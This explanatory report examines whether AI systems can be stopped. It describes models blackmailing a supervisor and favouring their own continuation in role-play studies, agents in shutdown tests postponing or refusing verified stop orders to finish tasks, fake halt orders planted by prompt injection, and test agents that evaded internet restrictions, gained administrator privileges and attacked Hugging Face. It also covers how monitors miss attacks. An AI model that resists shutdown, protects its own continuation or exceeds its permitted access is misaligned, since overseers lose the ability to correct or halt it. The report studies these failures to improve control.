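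The scenario was contrived, since it gave the model a damaging secret and few ways to respond besides blackmail. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in under 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic has since reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards never resort to blackmail in this test. That is a clear improvement, but the test was famous by then, and newer models may recognise it.

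Models also acted to preserve other models in a University of California study reported by Fortune (2026), perhaps because they had learned from human writing to protect others.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 1,000 invented decisions about whether a company should replace its AI system. Each model faced every decision twice, once as the installed system and once as the proposed replacement. The two systems' test scores were the same both times, and the replacement always scored slightly better on average. A model showed self-preservation bias if it recommended keeping the installed system when it played that system, but recommended switching when it played the replacement.

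Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40 per cent of decisions. The rate ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 78 per cent for a fast version of Grok 4. Newer models were not reliably better, since the rate was 20 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 61 per cent for GPT-5.2. More reasoning usually lowered the rate. One small OpenAI model's rate fell from 70 to 38 per cent when Migliarini and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from low to high.

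These rates do not show how often a model would resist its own shutdown. A model may be arguing for the role it was given, as a lawyer would after switching sides. Migliarini and colleagues tried to allow for this by asking the models to judge the same decisions as outsiders. The models' verdicts as outsiders mostly agreed with their verdicts as the replacement, so the inconsistency came mainly from their favoring the installed system when they played that role. This makes the bias look a little more like self-preservation, but the models were still giving recommendations in a role, with nothing at stake for them.

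A low rate does not always show good judgement either. When Migliarini and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 under its own name whether a rival should replace it, it said yes at least half the time for every rival, including some with worse published scores.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on a wider range of behaviour, using 904 scenarios. Another AI model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The models' highest average score in any of the six categories was 4.24, for accepting human correction and control. Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the others, and self-preservation was the only one of 37 behaviours that did not fit this pattern. That finding is tentative because it is based on only 24 models, but it suggests that developers should test for self-preservation separately, even in models that generally behave well.

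### Stopping in the middle of a job

All these scenarios were written as tests, and they cover few of the jobs that agents do. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn any recording of an agent at work into a shutdown test. Thornley, who proposed the neutral agents, is a co-author. The researchers cut the recording off at some point, add a message telling the agent to stop, and have a model write the next reply.

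The recordings came from three collections. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs in open-source software, Terminal-Bench 2 of difficult jobs done by typing commands, and SWE-chat of real developers' sessions with a coding agent. Biyani and colleagues took 50 tasks or sessions from each and used six requests:

- a plain "Stop now, please"
- an emergency halt from a human overseer
- an order to free up resources because another system has failed
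- a scheduled shutdown
- a notice that the team has cancelled the task
- a warning that the agent has used 95 per cent of its budget, with an order to stop

They inserted each request at ten points in each recording and tested seven models, for a total of 7 × 150 × 6 × 10 = 63,000 tests.

An agent also needs a way to check whether a shutdown request comes from someone entitled to make it. Each request in the main experiment therefore carried a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the agent's instructions specified which operator to trust. The agent could check the signature before choosing to stop, postpone the shutdown or refuse it. Biyani and colleagues counted a reply as non-compliant if the agent postponed, refused or tried to continue the task. They blocked any further work, so no reply had real effects.

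| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

These rates are low, and four of the seven models almost never disobeyed. But a company may run many agents at once. If it told 1,000 to stop and 1.4 per cent did not comply, about 14 would postpone, refuse or keep working. Repeating the request might well work, but the tests did not check this because each contained only one request.

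The table also leaves out some failures to stop, because replies that neither stopped nor did any work, such as empty or garbled ones, did not count as non-compliant. The models chose to stop in 97 per cent of replies on SWE-bench and SWE-chat but only 90 per cent on Terminal-Bench, where Qwen stopped 74 per cent of the time and DeepSeek 72 per cent. Claude Fable 5 had no non-compliant replies there but failed to register a decision in 6 per cent of cases. It is hard to say what a real agent would do after such a reply. Some would probably halt by accident, and others would be prompted again and carry on.

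A model can disobey one wording of a stop order much more often than its average suggests. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen disobeyed 27 per cent of the orders that cited a failure elsewhere, but only about 2 per cent of the notices that its task had been cancelled. On SWE-chat, it disobeyed the plain request to stop most often, 18 per cent of the time. A developer who tested only one wording could easily miss such a problem. Comparisons between the three collections are less reliable, because the agents used different interfaces and Biyani and colleagues had to score them by different rules.

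Some agents checked the signature, learned that the request was genuine and still did not stop. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the non-compliant replies followed a successful check, or about one in 120 of all replies. But in about a fifth of the non-compliant SWE-chat replies that Biyani and colleagues could classify by reason, the agent agreed to stop and chose the command for postponing instead.

### When the agent cannot check who is asking

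Most agents today receive instructions as plain text, with no signature. Biyani and colleagues tested each model 300 times without signatures on each of the two benchmarks. They report that Qwen's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench was 47.5 per cent, compared with 11.7 per cent when it could check signatures. Part of that difference comes from the scoring, because in the runs without signatures they also counted replies that neither stopped nor did any work as non-compliant. The next table gives a fairer comparison for Terminal-Bench by counting all replies that failed to stop, whatever else they did. Its last column gives the results of a further test, in which the request to stop was fake.

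| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

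Six of the seven models still stopped less often without signatures, and the drop was large for Kimi and Claude Fable 5. DeepSeek stopped much more often without them, possibly because the signature procedure had confused it; in the main experiment, a fifth of its replies registered no decision and contained no work. On SWE-bench the changes were smaller, and every model stopped at least 84 per cent of the time without signatures.

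Wording mattered even more than before. When the messages had no signatures, the models disobeyed the overseer's emergency halt in 3 per cent of Terminal-Bench tests and the budget warning in 31 per cent. Claude Fable 5 disobeyed 4 per cent of the halts and 70 per cent of the budget warnings, although the warning also told it to stop immediately.

### Obeying too little and obeying anyone

An agent that obeys every instruction to stop, whatever its source, is easy to sabotage. Agents read web pages, files and emails in which strangers can hide instructions, an attack called prompt injection. A rival could halt a company's agents by putting a fake order to stop in a document they were likely to read.

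Biyani and colleagues also tested whether agents would obey fake requests to stop. They planted copies of the overseer's emergency halt request in data that agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks, such as spreadsheets and code files, where the agents should have ignored it. Gemini stopped for 26 of the 32 fake requests, while Qwen ignored them all. Biyani and colleagues conclude that, without a way to check the source of a request, the agents that obey genuine requests most reliably are also the easiest to fool.

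The table supports this only in part. It compares obedience to six genuine requests with obedience to one fake, and the overseer's halt was the request models obeyed most readily. When this halt arrived in the usual place, also unsigned, Kimi and DeepSeek obeyed it every time and Claude Fable 5 obeyed it 96 per cent of the time. But Kimi and DeepSeek each obeyed only 5 of the 32 fakes, and Claude Fable 5 obeyed one. These models evidently used the message's location to judge whether it was genuine. Gemini obeyed the halt almost everywhere it appeared. With about 50 genuine halts and 32 fakes per model, the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between Gemini and Claude Fable 5 is too large to be due to chance.

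How suspicious an agent should be depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose there is a chance p that a request is genuine, that ignoring a genuine one does harm L, and that stopping for a fake does harm F. Stopping is then the better choice if

pL > (1 − p)F

If ignoring a genuine request to stop is 50 times as harmful as obeying a fake one, the agent should stop whenever the request has more than about a 2 per cent chance of being genuine. That threshold seems right for an agent fixing a bug, which loses little by stopping because it can resume later. If the agent is running a hospital's ventilation and the two mistakes are equally harmful, it should stop only if the request is more likely genuine than not.

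A signature helps because it moves p close to 0 or 1, however bad each of the two mistakes would be, but the agent has to check it. GPT-5.6 Sol obeyed nearly every genuine request on Terminal-Bench but confirmed the signature in only 7 per cent of tests. If it obeys forged requests as readily, an available signature will not protect it. Biyani and colleagues included forged requests only in the runs without signatures, so their results do not show how much signatures would reduce this kind of failure.

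### Why some models carry on

An unfinished task explains more of these results than any other factor. In the maths experiment, resistance disappeared when the shutdown came after the work was finished. In the signature tests, models in all three collections complied most often when notified that a team had cancelled the task. Cancelling a task removes the point of finishing it, but gives an agent that wants to keep running no extra reason to stop. The six requests also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

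Some agents said explicitly that they did not comply because the task came first. This reason appeared in 12 per cent of the non-compliant replies on SWE-bench, 22 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 26 per cent on SWE-chat. In one case, Kimi confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine and then postponed it because it had finished its fix but not yet submitted it.

The timing of non-compliance on SWE-bench fits this explanation. DeepSeek's rate rose from 1.6 per cent near the start of the recordings to 6.1 per cent near the end. Coding tests usually reward only finished jobs, which gives an agent a strong reason to keep going when it is almost done, whereas an agent rewarded for every step has less to lose by stopping as the job nears its end. On Terminal-Bench, however, Qwen's rate fell from 22 per cent to 3 per cent over the course of the recordings, mainly because it became less likely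 to call the request suspicious.

Ambiguous instructions also cause some of the failures to stop. An agent can read a warning about its budget as advice to hurry, as Kimi did when it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". This probably helps explain why the budget warning did so badly without signatures. Clearer wording should fix such cases, as it did in the maths experiment.

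On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason agents gave for not complying was doubt about the request's authority. It appeared in 39 per cent of non-compliant replies, and most of these came from Qwen. It is reasonable for an agent to be wary of a message that appears in the middle of its work, but these agents had been told how to check the signature, and few of those that expressed doubts did so. Qwen disobeyed less than 2 per cent of requests on Terminal-Bench after confirming the signature, compared with 29 per cent when it had not confirmed it. Confirming the signature may have made Qwen more likely to obey, or Qwen may have checked mostly when it would have obeyed anyway.

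An agent's stated reasons may not be what caused its behaviour. On SWE-bench, just over half of the non-compliant replies gave no reason. Another AI model sorted the stated reasons into categories, but none of the categories covered a wish to keep running. A reply that expressed this wish would probably have gone under "other", which held 5 to 12 per cent of the replies.

A model that recognises a test can behave better or worse as a result. Gemini 2.5 Pro often treated the shutdown notice in the maths experiment as a possible part of the puzzle, which would make getting round it seem like the right answer. But when Migliarini and colleagues told a reasoning version of Qwen3 that it was being evaluated, its bias fell from 33 to 20 per cent. Bias in the version without extended reasoning hardly changed.

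Biyani and colleagues therefore asked two other AI models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. With the shutdown request included, the average estimate was 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. The same judges gave separate transcripts from real use an average of 0.81, so they found the SWE-chat tests about as realistic as real conversations. Four of the tested models gave no non-compliant replies on SWE-chat, which is some evidence that they were not obeying merely because they had spotted a test. This evidence is indirect, because the judges' estimates don't measure whether the tested models recognised the tests.

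There is less evidence for a learned drive to persist, meaning a tendency to stay on regardless of the task. The best evidence is the blackmail experiment, in which models acted against their replacement even without a goal to protect. But language models also learn from many stories about machines that resist being shut down, and a scenario that resembles one may prompt them to continue the story. A strong general drive to persist should have shown up when the DeepMind researchers told models that they were about to be wiped and replaced, but it did not.

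Which explanation is right matters in practice because each calls for a different remedy. Developers can word instructions more clearly to remove ambiguity, and sign them to settle doubts about authority. A tendency to keep working until a task is finished is harder to remove, because developers deliberately train agents to persist through difficulties. The theory of instrumental goals predicts that this tendency will lead models to resist shutdown, so the finding that they resist "only" to finish their tasks confirms part of that theory.

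### From unfinished code to catastrophe

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will. He denies that this is much evidence that they would resist while their actions were leading to human extinction or a comparable disaster. He gives four reasons, all directed at the maths experiment:

- Nothing in the task could cause a catastrophe, or any significant harm.
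- It was a single study of a single task.
- The problem lay largely with Grok 4, which already had a reputation for being unusually unsafe, and the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.
- Clearer instructions, or an explanation of why the shutdown was needed, removed the resistance in later tests.

The signature tests weaken the second reason because they found non-compliance across 150 tasks and sessions, although all of these involved software. Their effect on the third is mixed. Grok 4.6 was among the most obedient models, which suggests that xAI fixed whatever was wrong with Grok 4 or that the maths experiment exposed an unusual weakness. But other developers' models now had the highest rates of non-compliance, so the problem is not limited to one company. The fourth reason also looks weaker, because a few agents confirmed that a clear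 request was genuine and still put their work first.

The six requests did not test the first reason, Thorstad's point that a request to stop can warn an agent of danger, because none of them said that the agent's own work was harming anyone. The closest was the order that cited a failed system, but it asked for resources, not for an end to something dangerous. An agent that puts a bug fix ahead of an unexplained order might still stop at once if told that the fix was about to cut off a hospital's power. Researchers could test this by adding such a reason to some of the requests.

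Biyani and colleagues note that their tests begin when the request to stop arrives, so the tests measure whether an agent complies and not whether it would try to prevent the request. An agent that persuaded its operator never to ask would get a perfect score. The maths experiment did let models interfere with the shutdown itself. Biyani and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by giving the agent access to the shutdown mechanism while it works on ordinary tasks.

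The goals in the signature tests also came from the people who set the tasks. A model might have learned another goal in training, as the CoinRun agent did, and that goal might give it a stronger reason to stay on than an unfinished bug fix. Biyani and colleagues propose running the same tests on models that researchers deliberately trained to have bad goals. If those models also stopped on request, that would show that the low rates in the main experiment are a poor guide to whether a model's goals are safe.

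## What it takes to stop an AI system in practice

Biyani and colleagues began each of their tests by ordering an agent to stop. In an emergency, before people can give that order, they have to notice that something is wrong, find out which system is causing it, and decide to stop it. Then they have to reach every running copy, halt anything the system has started, and check that the system has stopped. Any of these steps can fail even if the system does nothing to resist.

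The delays also add up. If a system does harm at a steady rate, the total is roughly

harm = rate × (time to notice + time to identify + time to decide + time to reach every copy) + harm from effects already set going

A switch that works in one second is therefore little help if people need a week to find out which system to switch off.

### The Hugging Face attack, date by date

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities with some of its usual safeguards removed, and the agents went looking for the answers to the test. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the earlier notice in which it first admitted its part (OpenAI, 2026), and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

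| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages without permission, and agents using the internet when they were not allowed to |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident, made repairs and later resumed its tests |
| 8 July | Agents regained access to the internet |
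| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which it had detected and contained |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to start stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |
| 28 July | OpenAI reported that it was still finding other affected accounts |

OpenAI's summary mentions no agent that refused an order to stop. More than seven weeks passed between the first signs and 19 July, mainly because people did not understand what they were seeing or did not think it was serious enough.

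### Noticing

OpenAI already had monitoring software that might have caught the agents. It read the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, and OpenAI used it on many training runs but not on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring of this kind of behaviour while investigating the incident, so the estimate is a poor guide to how well the monitors would catch something different.

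Anthropic's monitors caught 8 of 40 simulated attacks in every one of ten trials, caught 12 in only some trials, and missed 20 every time, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). So in an average trial they caught between 23 and 47 per cent of the attacks. METR separately spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which still have no fix.

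Making a monitor more sensitive also makes it raise more false alarms. Suppose 10 of a company's 100,000 daily agent runs are dangerous, and its monitor catches half of these but flags one harmless run in a thousand. Staff would get 5 real alerts a day and about 100 false ones, and would soon expect any alert to be false.

Other incidents took longer to come to light. On 18 June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about the access in August but did not report it to the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after it happened. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Meta has also admitted that one of its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. Anthropic and Meta came forward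 only after the Hugging Face attack, so there may well be earlier cases that nobody has looked for.

### Finding out whose system it is

Hugging Face's staff stopped the attack on the company's servers without knowing who was running the agents, and good defences can often do the same. In a government-backed British safety assessment in July, agents took 19 actions of their own accord against real people or organisations over ten test runs. The most serious, an attack on an open-source software project, failed, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*.

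But a victim can only shut the agents out, so whoever runs them has to switch them off. For a week after the attack ended, OpenAI did not know that it had to do this. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. During that week the agents had turned to OpenAI's internal network, where they eventually gained full control of a group of research computers.

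A government could face the same problem on a larger scale. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Officials in that position need to know which company can switch the agents off before they can tell it to do so.

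The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August (Turner, *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*). It recommends giving every agent its own identity and making its activity easy for outsiders to trace, for example by adding identifying information to the messages it sends. Such labels should work well for agents that stray by accident, but an agent that uses someone else's account will leave that person's name in the records instead.

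### Deciding to stop

On 27 June, OpenAI's staff correctly traced the suspicious activity to agents and then let the test continue. The company now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, they would probably have had to stop the test in June if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. Even a 30-minute delay can be expensive. Knight Capital would have lost about $300 million in that time at its average rate. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown, which would remove the delay but also interrupt useful work whenever a monitor raised a false alarm.

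People who understand the danger may still have a reason to delay shutting a system down. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told USA Today in September 2026 that shutting down a data centre stops all the work in it, which exposes the company to lawsuits and angry customers. He said it may never be rational for the company to shut down if it isn't liable for the damage that results from leaving the system running.

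Suppose that there is a chance p that an alert is real, that the system would then do damage L, and that stopping it costs S. If the company would have to pay only a share s of the damage, then stopping is worthwhile

for everyone together, if pL > S

for the company, if psL > S

If an AI system has a 5 per cent chance of causing $100 million in damage, the expected damage is $5 million. If stopping it costs $1 million, it should clearly be stopped. But a company that would pay for only a tenth of the damage expects to lose $0.5 million by carrying on, which is less than the cost of stopping. Fear for its reputation might still lead it to stop, but that is a weak protection if outsiders are unlikely to find out.

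It may also be unclear who decides whether to stop an AI system. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* points out that when a supplier builds an agent into software that another business uses, either the supplier or the customer's head of IT might claim the right to stop it. The NCSC advises organisations to name the people responsible for an agent's activity. Doing this in advance takes almost no effort and avoids an argument during an emergency.

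### Reaching every copy

The most capable AI systems run on many computers at once, so unplugging one computer would not stop them. According to The Indian Express (2026), the computers are spread over data centres in many countries, with backup systems that preserve the work if one of them fails. An owner who controls all of these machines can still stop the system with a software command. Cutting the power may not work, because the engineers have planned for power cuts.

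The model in a language-model agent usually runs on computers that belong to its developer or a cloud company, while the ordinary software around it, called the harness, may run on a customer's own machine. Stopping one may therefore leave the other running. The NCSC says that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately, and that this may mean restricting the agent's network access and cutting its connection to the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC also recommends keeping agents and models on separate infrastructure where possible, which makes the connection easier to cut.

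Some companies already sell switches of this kind. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, offers one that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's entire account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs for its work. MuleSoft claims that the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but the company is describing its own product.

Cutting the connection to one model does not stop a harness that can connect to another. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a harness needs only 20 to 30 lines of code, and that if OpenAI cut him off, he could switch to Anthropic, then to Amazon or Google, and finally to a Chinese model. He concludes that the only sure way to stop a harness would be to shut down the whole internet.

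Nguyen goes further, arguing that a model without a harness has no personality and so can't be rogue. The Hugging Face incident supports him in part. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions, its models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some comparisons. But the model evidently matters too, because one internal model was mainly responsible for the attack, and OpenAI found that training may have reinforced the behaviour behind it. A replacement might be less capable, or might refuse to continue what the first one had started, as some of OpenAI's own agents did when they saw what the others were doing. The harness also needs an account with the new provider, which the provider can close if it learns of the problem. Swapping models therefore makes an agent harder to stop, but it's an exaggeration to call the whole internet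 the only reliable switch.

### What goes on after the agent stops

Stopping an agent may not cancel a payment it has already told a bank to make, as Gulf News explains, and preventing further changes to customers' records does not correct the changes it has already made. The agent may appear inactive while other systems are still carrying out its earlier instructions. Someone has to list everything the agent could reach and check each item.

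OpenAI encountered a worse version of this problem on 19 July. In a separate test run, a different model found access that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator privileges. Stopping the earlier agents would not have prevented this.

OpenAI had already restarted its agents too soon once. After 5 July it repaired the fault its staff knew about, but those in charge of the response did not realise that agents had been communicating with one another. By 8 July the agents were online again and had found a new way to exchange messages. An outage can look like an ordinary technical fault, and people who treat it as one will restart the system without fixing the real problem.

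It is also hard to know when an investigation is complete. A week after disclosing its involvement, OpenAI reported that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack, and a few more in other tests. It asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The Medicare access, on 18 June, fell outside those dates. The NCSC recommends that, where possible, organisations keep logs that nobody can alter, so that investigators can trust them. Such logs matter more when the agents under investigation can gain an administrator's powers.

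### Pauses that worked

Developers have also stopped AI systems. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Because Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, the order amounted to a global shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model and removed researchers' access to it. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

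During these August pauses, the companies knew what was running, owned or rented the computers, and had no customers who relied on the unfinished models. Pausing was still expensive, and OpenAI wrote of "significant cost and delays to frontier research". It is encouraging that two competitors paused anyway, though they did so after serious accidents and under public scrutiny.

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI's largest run restarted following the first pause, an agent in training got past the restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had also paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any other use of them with tools, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to the discovery that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra,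 a model it had planned to release in October, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

### Speed and copies

British foreign-policy officials once asked the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut whether people could simply unplug an AI that became too dangerous. His answer, in Sourbut's *Can't we just unplug it?*, is that a system becomes harder to unplug if it:

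- gains power or does harm faster than people can react
- does so without anyone noticing
- has no single point of failure
- supports other things that people value
- can defend itself, with weapons, hacking, propaganda or the law
- can copy itself or grow

Enough of any one of these properties makes a system very hard to stop. Engineers build in some of them on purpose, because customers want fast services that survive a power cut. Sourbut deliberately leaves aside whether the system has any motive to stay on.

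Delay makes a program that copies itself harder to stop. Suppose a program starts as one copy and the number of copies doubles each day. If people notice it after ten days, there will be about 1,000 copies. If they take another ten days to trace it and agree on what to do, they will have to find about a million.

Computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, give an idea of how hard it can be to stop an AI system. Microsoft issued a fix for the flaw behind the Conficker worm in October 2008, before the worm appeared. Three years later, Microsoft was still detecting Conficker on about 1.7 million computers, because so many owners had not installed the fix or had weak passwords. WannaCry, a worm that locked people's files in 2017, was easier to stop. It checked a web address before attacking each machine, and when a security researcher registered that address,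 most of the spread ended. This accidental off switch worked even on copies that nobody had located, but it did not unlock the files WannaCry had already locked.

A large language model is much harder to copy than a worm. A worm may take up a few megabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a million megabytes, and sending it over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes

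8 × 10¹² bits / 10⁸ bits per second = 80,000 seconds

or about 22 hours. Ordinary computers could not run it when it arrived. This is a good reply to anyone who imagines a powerful model hiding on millions of home computers. It is less reassuring about copies that move from one data centre to another, since a connection a hundred times faster would need only 13 minutes.

People also copy open-weight models for their own reasons, so these models can spread without escaping. OpenAI expects open models to soon match the abilities of the models that attacked Hugging Face. Stealing a model's parameters could have the same effect as publishing them. Partly for this reason, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) urges governments to help protect developers' parameters.

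### Dependence

People who would lose something valuable if an AI system were shut down have a reason to oppose the shutdown. Sourbut asks who "we" are in "can't we just unplug it?", since "we" includes these people. He expected the first resistance to come perhaps as much from emotional attachment as from economic need. The protests that brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 support his view, although they delayed its retirement by only six months. Users might have protested less if OpenAI had told them the model was about to do serious damage.

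Depending on an AI to run part of a hospital or a power grid would be more serious, because stopping it could hurt people immediately. Some defences against rogue agents also depend on AI. Hugging Face's security team was using its own open-source models to reconstruct the attack when OpenAI got in touch, and both OpenAI and Anthropic use AI to watch their agents. Turning off every model would also turn off these defences. Being able to stop one agent or account is therefore more useful in most emergencies than being able to stop everything.

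Sourbut recommends that people avoid relying on capable but unproven systems and plan how to limit the damage if they have to shut one down. A hospital, for example, could practise for a day without its AI, as it already does for power cuts.

Businesses can also make agents stop by default. Jim Sherlock, of the security company ProCircular, recommends credentials that expire after a set time. If credentials expire after eight hours, an unwatched agent loses its access by then, even if nobody has noticed a problem. This works only if a person thinks before renewing the credentials and the agent can't get others.

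### Do powerful models need visible data centres?

A sceptic can reply that stopping an AI system is easier than this suggests. The most capable models need thousands of expensive chips, huge amounts of electricity and constant maintenance, and the buildings that house them are easy to find. Vermeer agrees that shutting down a single building or data centre "could be trivially easy", since someone can cut the power or the internet connection.

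The sceptic is largely right about training, which keeps many chips busy for weeks or months. Running a finished model takes much less hardware. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would fit in the memory of 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and two ordinary AI servers can hold that many. One copy could run unnoticed among the workloads of any cloud company's customers, but it could do far less than a hundred thousand copies, which would need a large data centre or many small ones, and someone to pay for them. The need for computers therefore limits how powerful a hidden system can become, but it does not guarantee that people can find it.

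Authorities would also have to know where the system is running. The Future Society's *AI security policy* says that no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, proposed in 2024 that chips work only with a valid licence, so that withdrawing it would stop them wherever they were. Versions of this technology exist, but Axios reports that they would have to become much harder to tamper with, and that every country with advanced chips would have to take part. Chips already in use that don't require a licence would keep working.

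### If an AI has already spread around the world

Local switches can't handle an AI that has spread around the world and threatens large numbers of people. RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone in that case.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer estimates that a strong pulse from one explosion covers about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the strength of the pulse tenfold, and data centres may well have similar protection. The power grid would probably suffer more damage than the AI's computers. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions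 for an attack and retaliate.

Another option is to shut down the internet, by interfering with the systems that direct its traffic or by physically disconnecting its main links. This could slow an AI's spread and keep its copies from coordinating, but the internet has so many alternative routes that some would probably survive. People would also lose the communications they needed to organise a response. The remaining option is to release specialised AI programs to hunt down the rogue AI or compete with it for computers. Vermeer considers this speculative, and people might lose control of these programs too.

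He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should prepare together before a crisis instead of relying on one country to act at the last minute. His extreme scenario assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers, which no current system can do. He also leaves out less drastic local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres.

Planners also need to prepare for incidents that fall between a faulty agent in one company and a worldwide emergency. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be impossible. If control can't be regained, planners can only prepare by making society harder for an AI to attack, and that work has to start before the incident.

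## Laws and proposals that require an off switch

So far, companies have mostly decided for themselves whether to build an off switch and when to use it. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have tried to require that AI systems can be stopped, and some would let a government order a stop. As of December 2026, none of the measures below yet requires companies to have an off switch.

| Measure | Who must be able to stop what | Who may order a stop | Status in December 2026 |
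|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Human overseers: a high-risk AI system | Nobody named; the organisation using it must suspend it if it appears dangerous | Law since 2024; this duty starts in December 2027 |
| California's SB 1047 | Developers: their largest models | The developer | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large AI companies: models they offer to others | The US Secretary of Homeland Security | In a House committee |
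| AI Emergency Button Act | Developers: advanced models | The developer | Blocked in the Senate; a House bill has the same name |
| Governor Newsom's order | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Asks a panel to study the idea |
| Licensed chips | The issuer of licences: advanced AI chips | The issuer | A proposal only |

### Europe's stop button

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, mark exams or help run power grids. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The safe state matters because stopping some machines abruptly, such as those in a chemical plant, can cause the accident the operator wanted to prevent.

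An organisation that uses a high-risk system must suspend it if there is reason to think it poses a serious risk. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, objects that the Act does not specify who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or when the system may restart. National regulators can make a company correct, withdraw or recall a risky system, but that power is too slow for an emergency. Providers must test high-risk systems before selling them, though Article 14 does not require regular tests of the stop function.

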